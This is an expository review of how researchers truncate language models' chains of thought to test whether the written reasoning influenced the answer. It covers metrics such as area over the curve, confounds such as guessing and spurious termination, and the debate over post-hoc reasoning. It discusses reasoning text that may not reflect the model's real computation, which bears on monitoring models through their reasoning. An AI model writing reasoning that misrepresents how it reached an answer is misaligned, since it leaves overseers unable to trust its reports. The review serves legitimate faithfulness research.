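# When a truncated chain of thought gives the same answer: post-hoc reasoning, early convergence or confirmation

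## How a chain of thought is truncated and what is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The model can answer a question at once or write out some working first. This working, from the end of the question to the start of the final answer, is the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and got models to produce it by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight such examples, PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

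Prompted chains of this kind are short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), they averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. In one example, 30% of Huhulians, an imaginary people, own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. After the cue "Let's think step by step", the model restated the figures, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and picked the option 7.2%.

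The leading models now write far more because their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for enclosing its reasoning between two markers, but put no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the responses grew to thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its results, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, without being explicitly taught to. Length also varies with the problem. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, counted an average of 755 tokens per GSM8K problem for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and 12,160 per AIME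 problem. Deleting the last quarter of a chain therefore removes one sentence if the chain has four, but about three thousand tokens from an average AIME chain, and a good part of those tokens may be rechecking.

A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people would like to use it as one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope in AI safety that someone who reads the reasoning could find malicious intentions or flawed logic and respond. But the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not depend on whether the text described the computation that produced the answer. Text can read well whether or not it helps a model reach correct answers.

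### Faithfulness, influence and post-hoc reasoning

The standard definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will be wrong about some inputs.

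Influence is the causal effect of the written reasoning on the final answer. It is easier to test than faithfulness, because an experimenter can change or remove text and see whether the answer changes. Testing faithfulness would require comparing the text with the model's internal process, and Lanham and colleagues name the lack of independent access to that process as a key limitation of their work. The literature often conflates influence and faithfulness. For instance, *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps, which is a definition of influence.

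Post-hoc reasoning is text that a model produces after it has already settled on the conclusion the text appears to support. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but as Lanham and colleagues point out, this order does not mean that the reasoning caused the answer. They introduced the truncation test to look for post-hoc reasoning.

### The procedure

The test, also known as early answering, has five steps:

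1. Let the model write its full reasoning and its final answer.
2. Split the reasoning into n steps.
3. Keep the first k steps (the prefix) and delete everything after them (the tail). The cut k runs from 0, which leaves no reasoning, to n, which leaves all of it.
4. After the prefix, add a marker that ends the reasoning and a prompt for the answer.
5. Record the answer the model now gives, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

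The answer at the last step is called the forced answer. The prefix contains only the model's own words, unedited, and the model cannot write a new ending to the chain before it answers. Testing every cut takes n + 1 queries per chain.

Laboratories differ on almost every detail, including where they cut the chain of thought. A step is usually a sentence, but Boppana and colleagues use paragraphs, and *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) cuts at every tenth of the token count. A reported position therefore depends on the unit, because the first 70% of the sentences may not contain 70% of the tokens.

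How experimenters end the reasoning depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues, working with a prompted model, added a new user question asking for the single most likely answer given all of the above. Reasoning models have a special marker that closes the reasoning, which experimenters insert by hand. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) follow it with "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model only has to fill in the answer. They concede that this wording pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. The forced answer may therefore not show what the model had concluded.

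For multiple-choice questions, Ballon and colleagues let the model produce exactly one token and record the probability of each answer letter at that position. Free-form answers require a rule for when two answers count as the same, and more answers will count as unchanged under a looser rule. Scalena and colleagues use a checker that accepts equivalent answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task whose answer is a search query, and counts two queries as equal if their numerical representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

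One forced answer per cut can also miss a change in the probabilities of the possible answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a more compute-intensive variant with 100 forced answers at each sentence. The importance of a sentence is then the difference between the distributions of answers before and after it, computed as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

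### Same-answer rate, area over the curve and log-probability

The same-answer rate at a given cut is the share of cases in which the forced answer equals the answer after the full reasoning, whether or not that answer is correct. Plotting this rate against the fraction of the reasoning that the model still sees gives a curve that normally ends at or near 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between this curve and the 100% line, with the length of the reasoning scaled to 1. It is zero if the forced answer always matches, even with no reasoning, and it grows as the model needs more of the text to reach its final answer.

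Here is an invented example, a multiple-choice question with four reasoning steps and the final answer D:

| Cut after step | Forced answer | Same as final answer | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | no | 0.10 |
| 1 | B | no | 0.15 |
| 2 | D | yes | 0.60 |
| 3 | D | yes | 0.90 |
| 4 | D | yes | 0.95 |

The convergence point is the earliest cut at which the forced answer matches the final answer and continues to match at every later cut. Here it is step 2. For the AOC, a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and straight lines join the points (the trapezoid rule). The four intervals are each 0.25 wide and have average heights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, so the AOC is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

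Two chains with the same AOC can settle on their answers at different steps. Suppose the forced answers had been B, D, B, D, D. The average heights are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the AOC is again 0.375, but the convergence point has moved to step 3. In practice, researchers compute the AOC over many chains, which further hides the individual paths. Lanham and colleagues calculated it separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results, weighting each length by its share of the chains. The AOC ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 across their eight tasks.

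Matching is all or nothing. In the table the forced answer is D from cut 2 onwards, yet the last two steps raise the probability of D from 0.60 to 0.95. The truncation log-probability picks this up. In the definition that Swaroop and colleagues give, the score of step i is the drop in the log-probability of the final answer a when step i and all later steps are missing:

score(i) = log p(a | question, all n steps) − log p(a | question, steps 1 to i − 1)

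With natural logarithms, step 3 in the example scores log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46, and step 4 scores about 0.05. Step 1, where truncation removes the whole chain of thought, scores 2.25. A high score means that the model's confidence in its answer depended on the reasoning from that step to the end as a block, so the score can't be attributed to that step alone. A low score means that the steps before it already make the answer nearly as likely as the full text does.

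Measured values vary widely. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on final answers only and report a mean drop of 3.95 on GSM8K. A drop of that size makes the answer about 52 times less likely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, they report a mean drop of 0.21, equivalent to making the answer about 1.2 times less likely.

### When the answer settled

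Many papers report how far into its reasoning a model "settled", "converged" or "committed". These words refer to at least three different measurements, which can give very different points in the same chain. A second invented example has six steps and the final answer D. The last column gives the model's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely answer at that point.

| Cut after step | Forced answer | Confidence |
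|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.45 |
| 1 | D | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.50 |
| 3 | D | 0.45 |
| 4 | D | 0.50 |
| 5 | D | 0.95 |
| 6 | D | 0.97 |

The answer first matches the final answer at step 1. It last changes at step 3, which is the convergence point. Confidence rises most at step 5, from 0.50 to 0.95. Depending on which of these counts as the point where the answer settled, five, three or one of the reasoning steps came after it.

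*TRACES* (2026) uses a version of the first match, taking the first step at which the model expresses the correct answer. An early lucky guess counts, even if the model drops that answer a sentence later.

Liu and Wang place convergence at the last change of answer. They divide its position by the number of steps, so an answer that becomes stable at step 7 of 10 has a convergence ratio of 0.7. Datta and colleagues find the same point from the last pair of neighbouring cuts with different answers. However, a single stray answer near the end of a long chain moves the convergence point there. Datta and colleagues found that stray answers are common, with about three brief flips per chain on multiple-choice and numeric questions, each reversed within a few steps. They therefore also report a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of consecutive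 steps.

Scalena and colleagues use the largest jump in confidence. This suits chains in which confidence rises abruptly, as it did in most of theirs. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They excluded chains where the model answered correctly without reasoning and chains where the full reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter makes the jump easier to locate, but it also removes the chains in which a correct answer was available from the start, so the average positions they report for the jump do not represent all chains.

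There is evidence that the first match and the last change can fall at different points in a chain. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave partial solutions of addition problems to three training stages of the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and forced an answer at each natural break. Among chains that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Measured by the first match, many of these answers settled at cut 0. Dalton also counted how many answers had become correct for good, including chains that ended wrongly in the total. Halfway through, between 0 and 18.8% had done so, depending on which training stage wrote the reasoning and which one read it.

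While the model is still writing, a long run of identical forced answers does not establish that it has converged. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) shows a chain that returned 37 at ten consecutive cuts and ended on 46. The convergence point can be identified only from the complete chain.

Dalton, *TRACES* and *Settle* (2026) measure when the forced answer becomes correct, while the others measure when it matches the model's own final answer. The two measures agree if the final answer is correct. If it is wrong, a measure based on correctness has no settling point, and *TRACES* then assigns the last step, even if the forced answer was the same wrong answer from the first sentence. The model's own final answer is the better reference for judging whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

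### Readings of an unchanged answer

In the first invented example, the forced answer is D from step 2 onwards, and deleting steps 3 and 4 does not change it. The forced answer may be an artefact of the prompt, which extracted a guess before the model had reached a conclusion. Or steps 1 and 2 may have been enough for the model to reach the answer, which is early convergence.

That second reading leaves open what steps 3 and 4 did. They may have been confirmatory exploration, meaning a check or a trial of alternatives that could have overturned D but supported it. They may have been inert, meaning they did not affect the answer and would not have done so even if D had been wrong. Or they may have been post-hoc reasoning, an argument for D written after D was settled. More than one of these can be true of the same chain. For example, a model can converge early and then write one step that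 is a real check and another that is inert.

If the forced answer had been D at every cut, including the cut at 0, another possible explanation would be that the answer was pre-committed, meaning the model had settled on it before writing any reasoning.

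## The argument that an unchanged answer shows post-hoc reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced the truncation test to detect post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written too late to affect the answer. They wanted to know whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answers, including in high-stakes settings such as medicine. They worked by elimination, testing separately for several ways the reasoning could be unfaithful. In their example of truncation, a model has to work out 5!. Its full reasoning expands this to 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, multiplies it out and reaches 120. If the reasoning is cut off after the expansion, the model answers 50, so the multiplication made a difference. An answer of 120 at that point would have counted as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

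### Results on eight benchmarks

The main model had 175 billion parameters, and Anthropic had fine-tuned it as a helpful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. Lanham and colleagues picked eight multiple-choice benchmarks on which they expected reasoning to help, sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and made the model answer after every sentence. The table gives the early-answering AOC, which is higher if the model needed more of the chain of thought, and the percentage of questions the model got right.

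| Benchmark | Content | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
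| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | harder school science | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC (Easy) | school science | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases, and the forced answer often didn't match the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning. On the three science benchmarks with the lowest rates, the reasoning changed the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. A test that planted mistakes in the reasoning ranked the benchmarks in almost the same order, and replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy.

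The researchers were surprised that the AOC hardly tracked the gain in accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC but gained only one point. HellaSwag lost almost five points but has a higher AOC than four benchmarks that gained. AQuA is the exception, with both the highest AOC and the largest gain. The correlation between AOC and gain is about 0.7 across all eight benchmarks, but about −0.1 without AQuA. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even where it does not improve performance. On LogiQA, the reasoning must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

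The AOC follows accuracy without reasoning much more closely, with a correlation of about −0.94. Part of this correlation is arithmetic. On ARC (Easy), the model was wrong 4% of the time both with and without reasoning. Two correct answers to the same question must match, so the answers with and without reasoning could differ in at most 8% of cases, whatever role the text played, and the same-answer rate at cut 0 had to be at least 92%. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, almost any same-answer rate was possible. A low AOC on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what the reasoning did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that AQuA and LogiQA may have high AOCs because the model could not do those tasks well without written reasoning.

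### Larger models and easier problems

Lanham and colleagues then asked whether a different model would reason more faithfully on the benchmarks with low scores. They tested assistants of different sizes, up to the same 175 billion parameters, and compared only the answers each gave with no reasoning and with its full reasoning. This is the truncation test at cut 0, which they had found to predict the full AOC well with much less computation.

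On seven of the eight benchmarks, the reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. On six, it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than any other model's, including the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not yet use a chain of thought, since it improved their accuracy little or not at all.

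They checked this with addition problems, varying the difficulty by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at a given size it was higher on the easier versions. They therefore advised that where faithful reasoning matters, it may be necessary to use a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy problems.

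The advice depends on reading the same-answer rate as a measure of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) give reasons to doubt that reading in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated the size comparison on open models. In Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the same-answer rate on the multiple-choice benchmarks again rose with size. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it fell until about 1 billion and then rose. On addition, they did not find that the turning point moved with difficulty, though three sizes of Llama 2 may be too few to detect a shift.

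The high rates in the smallest models turned out to have a mundane cause. These models tend to pick a favourite letter regardless of the question, and a model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this as follows:

normalised rate = (same-answer rate with and without reasoning) / (same-letter rate after shuffling the options)

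A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1. Suppose another model chooses among four options by their content and gives the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time. After a shuffle, it will choose the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so it scores roughly 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. With this correction, the small models no longer look especially unfaithful, and a straight-line fit between the measure and accuracy accounts for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before. Part of that fit is probably built into the formula, because a more capable model has a smaller denominator. Whatever the exact figure, Bentham and colleagues caution against using the rate as a measure of faithfulness. If it were one, capable models whose written reasoning seems plausible would have to reason differently from people wherever they do a task well.

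The size trend reverses on some tasks. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models of up to 14 billion parameters track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Without the written steps, the capable models were right 4.1% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, the rate expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. Xin then replaced one arrangement in the reasoning with a wrong one and let the model continue. The final answer followed the altered step in 16–18% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 models and in 97–100% for the largest.

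With only two swaps, accuracy without writing did rise with size, from 9% to 58% in the post-trained Qwen3 models, and Xin expects reliance on the text to eventually fall on such problems. Xin's test differs from truncation, covers one artificial task, and was run with the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode switched off. But its results fit the addition results. A larger model leaves more answers unchanged on problems it can solve without writing, but on problems it can't, it may depend on its text more than a smaller model does. The 2023 size trend therefore largely reflects how hard those benchmarks were for those models.

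### The argument in four premises

The inference from an unchanged answer to post-hoc reasoning takes up only a few lines in the original paper. If further steps no longer change the answer, Lanham and colleagues reason, the model must have produced them "after the conclusion was already inevitable". And since post-hoc reasoning does not change the answer, "there is no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful". Written out, the argument has four premises:

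1. The forced answer shows what the model had concluded at the cut.
2. If the forced answer equals the final answer, the model had settled on its conclusion by then.
3. The text it wrote after that made no difference to the answer, so that text is post-hoc.
4. Post-hoc text gives no reason to expect faithfulness.

Each of these premises can be false while the others hold. Premise 1 fails if the forced answer is only a guess, and premise 2 fails if the answer changes again at a later cut. Premise 3 is that if the text made no difference this time, the answer was already settled, but a check that could have failed and happened to pass also makes no difference. Premise 4 fails if text that did not influence the answer can, for some other reason, still accurately describe how the model reached it.

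The four premises concern only the tail, but people often draw a conclusion about the whole chain of thought, usually without stating the extra step. In the earlier four-step example, the forced answer changed from B to D at step 2 and then stayed at D. At most, the argument shows that steps 3 and 4 were post-hoc. Steps 1 and 2 changed the answer, so by the same test they were not post-hoc. The tail is the whole chain only if the forced answer at cut 0 already matches the final answer.

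An average AOC does not show this distinction. Suppose that every chain has four sentences and that the model's answer always becomes stable after the first. The AOC is then 0.125, close to the value for MMLU. It is also 0.125 if the answer becomes stable only after the fourth sentence in one chain out of seven and is stable from the start in the other six. In the first case, every chain has an opening sentence that mattered and three that may be post-hoc. In the second, six chains may be post-hoc from the first word and one is not post-hoc. The same-answer rate at cut 0 separates the two cases, because it is 0% in the first and about 86% in the second.

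Because papers define post-hoc reasoning differently, readers can easily mistake a finding about the end of a chain for one about the whole chain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins. By that definition, a chain that converges at its second sentence is not post-hoc, although its later sentences are post-hoc in the sense that Lanham and colleagues use. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains, lists post-hoc reasoning as one of two kinds of unfaithfulness, which makes premise 4 part of its definition. A reader who combines the 2023 test with these later definitions can conclude from "the last two sentences changed nothing" that the reasoning is unfaithful, without any evidence for the steps in between.

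The original paper is more careful than that. Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning may be unfaithful even if it is not post-hoc, "nor does being post-hoc exclude faithfulness". They claim only that reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They also concede that they lacked "a separate way by which to understand the model's real internal reasoning process", so they could not say whether their list of hypotheses was complete or how much weight each experiment deserved. These reservations are missing from the caption of the results table, which equates a higher AOC with greater faithfulness, and from the abstract, which states that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

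### The test as a faithfulness score

Researchers began to use the test as a score at once. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a companion paper that came out at the same time and shares many authors, compared three ways of getting a model to reason:

- In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in free text.
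- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a series of subquestions and answers them in the same text. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and then picks "yes".
- In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then receives the collected answers for a final decision.

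The model was an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, and the test set had 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. Truncation sensitivity in the table below is the AOC on a scale from 0 to 100, this time from a single curve for chains of all lengths. The last row gives the average change in accuracy when the prompt pushes the model towards a particular answer, for instance when the user suggests a wrong one.

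| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by planted mistakes (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues scaled the last three measures to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged them into one faithfulness score, on which factored decomposition came first and ordinary chain of thought last. Factored decomposition also came first on each measure, but the order of the other methods varied. Ordinary chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition scored almost the same on truncation and far apart on planted mistakes, and the biased prompts reversed their order. Their overall ranking therefore depends on weighting the three measures equally, and the researchers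 had no ground truth to justify any weighting. They say that better tools could change their conclusions, and that four benchmarks and one model are limited evidence.

The four premises lead from an unchanged answer to a lack of reasons for trust, but using truncation as a score also treats a changed answer as a reason for trust. Lanham and colleagues ruled out that inference when they wrote that reasoning which is not post-hoc may still be unfaithful. The score of 20.5 does show that the reasoning had more influence on the answers. In factored decomposition, the final decision draws on facts that the model worked out in other contexts, so deleting them removes information that the model must then supply again from memory. However, the answers were right less often than with ordinary chain of thought, and they were only 2.1 points more accurate than answers that the model gave after seeing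 worked examples, with no reasoning of its own.

Both 2023 papers used assistants that wrote short, prompted chains, so their results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, but later papers still use the scoring method. Swaroop and colleagues call their log-probability version "truncation faithfulness" and credit it to Lanham and colleagues. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) reduces the test to a binary score. Mehta gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models from late 2025, asking them once to think step by step and once to give only the number. A chain scores 0, for unfaithful, if the two answers match, and 1 if they differ. The average scores were 0.54 for GPT-5.2, 0.44 for DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.26 for Gemini-3-flash.

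On grade-school arithmetic, this kind of score penalises a model for being able to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Mehta notes that the test measures whether the reasoning was necessary, and that asking for only the number may trigger different processing in the model. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's chains whose answer differed from the direct answer rose from 0.27 to 0.89. Drawing more chains from the same model should leave that share roughly unchanged, so a jump this large suggests a fault in the measurement.

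*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) keeps the idea, but as one of three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The text must reduce uncertainty about the answer (sufficiency), the prompt must add little once the text is known (completeness), and changing the text must change the answer (necessity). In this scheme, necessity separates real reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation. An unchanged forced answer is evidence about necessity, but only for the text the experimenter removed.

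The planted-mistakes test of 2023 ranked the benchmarks much as truncation did, but two recent papers found little agreement between early answering and other measures. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful chains mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and unchanged answers mostly where it was strong. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared two measures across 56 combinations of model and benchmark. The first, which is close to an early-answering test, was the share of chains in which the model's internal probability for the answer had passed a threshold by the midpoint. The second was how closely the timing of the model's internal commitment matched the timing of the answer in the text. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.048, which is practically zero. A model can commit early and also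 state its answer early, in which case the two timings match.

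## Whether a forced answer shows what the model had concluded

The first premise, that the forced answer shows what the model had concluded when its reasoning was cut off, is doubtful because a model made to answer immediately will usually give an answer even if it hasn't finished reasoning. That answer may match the final one by luck. Forcing an answer can also hide a conclusion the model had already reached.

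### Guesses from unfinished reasoning

Mo and colleagues examined how much a run of identical forced answers reveals about the state of the reasoning. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, solve problems from three mathematics benchmarks, and saved each complete chain. After every 64 tokens of a saved chain, they added a request for the answer and let the model write at most 32 tokens. These answers never went back into the chain, so asking for them could not alter the reasoning.

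Three consecutive forced answers agreed at some point in 679 of 684 chains, and in half of the chains this happened within the first tenth of the text. These early answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the final answers to the same problems. When agreement first formed between 40% and 60% of the way through, the answer was right 77% of the time, but agreement first formed that late in few chains.

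Some of the early answers could hardly have been conclusions. In one problem, the sine of an angle is 7/25 and the task is to find the cosine of another angle, which is −24/25. The model answered 0 at 27 consecutive cuts, covering nearly half the chain, and then gave a series of option letters before giving the right value. In another problem, the task is to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The problem has no answer options, but the forced answer was the letter D for more than two thirds of the chain. The right answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut.

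To separate such placeholders from real conclusions, Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two different wordings after the same frozen prefix. If the model had settled on an answer, right or wrong, both wordings should have produced it. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 pairs, the two wordings were right almost equally often, so the disagreement did not arise simply because one wording was worse. Two wordings can also produce the same placeholder, so the 46% agreement in the first tenth is not an estimate of how often the model had settled on an answer.

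Two annotators also read 134 cases in which successive forced answers agreed but were wrong. They judged that the model had not converged on any answer in 56.7% of them, that the answer was an artefact of the requested format in 18.7%, and that the model had settled on a wrong value in 24.6%. These cases come from one model on one benchmark. Chains were capped at 3,072 tokens and only a short run of agreement was required, which makes unfinished reasoning more common among the cases.

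A forced answer is less likely to change later if it has stayed the same over more consecutive cuts, but this effect levels off. When answers were forced every 128 tokens, 10.6% of those that had stayed the same for 12 cuts in a row later changed, compared with 7.0% for 24 cuts and 7.2% for 30. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so each new match adds little independent evidence.

The truncation test counts a change if the forced answer is 0 and the final answer is −24/25. On free-form mathematics, a placeholder seldom equals the final answer, so guessing raises the same-answer rate only slightly. Guessing raises it more on multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options will often match.

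A forced answer may also be copied from the prefix. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished chain tend to repeat whatever answer the text states, even when it conflicts with the steps. When the experimenters instead stopped models during their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of the chains that would end correctly gave the right answer after the first step. A prefix containing "so perhaps 12" might therefore produce the forced answer 12 before the model has decided whether 12 is right.

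### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning after an experimenter inserts the marker that should end it. They tested four models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, using two early-stopping methods to decide where to insert the marker. The models could then write answers of any length.

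The sign of this was a second end-of-reasoning marker, which the model itself wrote later in the answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of answers with a second marker ranged from 1.3% (Qwen3-14B) to 33.9% (QwQ-32B), depending on the model and the stopping method. It was zero when the model had ended its reasoning on its own. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on the MATH benchmark, the share was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths.

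The text before the second marker looked like the reasoning that the cut had removed. It often contained "Wait", a word these models use when they reconsider a step, and it tended to be longer when the cut had removed more. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. In a truncation test, an answer nominally forced at 10% of the chain may therefore have come after thousands of further tokens of reasoning.

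They suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted marker. To produce each token, a model computes a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that determine how much each one contributes. The researchers added a constant α to the marker's score while the model wrote its answer, which multiplies the marker's weight relative to the other tokens by e^α. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they used an α of 4, which gives a factor of about 55. With one of the stopping methods, the rate of spurious termination in that model fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. In QwQ-32B, with an α of 2, the same method's rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%, so too little attention to the marker can't be the whole explanation.

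Strengthening the marker also showed that the extra reasoning had been useful. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% among the 99 MATH answers in which the DeepSeek model had originally resumed reasoning. It rose slightly among the other 401, so the stronger marker itself did not damage the answers. The model had evidently not finished all of those 99 problems when its reasoning was cut off, even though it went on to answer most of them correctly.

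Simpler fixes worked about as well for this model. Repeating the marker cut the rate to 4.4%, and adding a phrase that announced the answer just before the marker cut it to 0.1%. Forbidding the model to write a second marker reduced the count to zero but only hid the problem, since the average answer grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy dropped by about four points.

The stopping methods set their cuts by confidence or agreement, so the rates at arbitrary cuts may differ. Tests that read a single answer letter avoid the problem, because the model has no room to continue reasoning. The problem is most serious in tests that allow a free-form reply, especially at cut 0, where the reasoning section is left empty. There, QwQ-32B wrote answers averaging 4,794 tokens and resumed reasoning in 60.3% of them. It was right 79.7% of the time, against 83.1% with its full reasoning. This small gap doesn't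 show that reasoning hardly mattered, because the model often reasoned in its answer instead.

### Matches by chance

Suppose that a share s of the chains have settled by the cut, and that in the rest the forced answer is a random guess among k options. The settled chains all match their final answers, and one in k of the others matches by luck. The same-answer rate r is then

r = s + (1 − s)/k, which gives s = (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

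If chains that haven't settled on an answer guess at random among four options, a same-answer rate of 70% means that 60% of the chains had settled (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70). On yes-or-no questions, the same rate would mean that only 40% had settled. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar rescaling to compare agreement across tests with different numbers of options. The correction estimates the overall share of settled chains but can't identify which chains matched by chance.

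Datta and colleagues treat forced answers as the model's decisions, and report that the answer never switched on about half of their four-option questions. Some of those answers may have been guesses that matched the final answer by chance. If every model that hadn't settled on an answer guessed at random and kept that guess until its reasoning produced an answer, a quarter of the guesses would have matched, and only a third of the chains would have been settled from the start. If the guesses changed along the way, fewer would have matched throughout, so under random guessing the true share of settled chains is between a third and a half.

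Models do not always guess evenly, and a preference for one letter can make chance matches much more common. The preference has this effect only if the final answers lean towards the same letter. A model that always guesses D will still match 25% of the time if the final answers are spread evenly. In general, the chance of a match is the sum, over the letters, of the share of guesses times the share of final answers. If D makes up 70% of both and the other letters 10% each, it is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The formula above then needs 0.52 in place of 1/k:

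| Same-answer rate | Settled, if guesses match 25% of the time | Settled, if guesses match 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 17% |
| 70% | 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 87% | 79% |

Chance therefore cannot explain away the very high same-answer rates on easy benchmarks, but it can account for much of a middling one.

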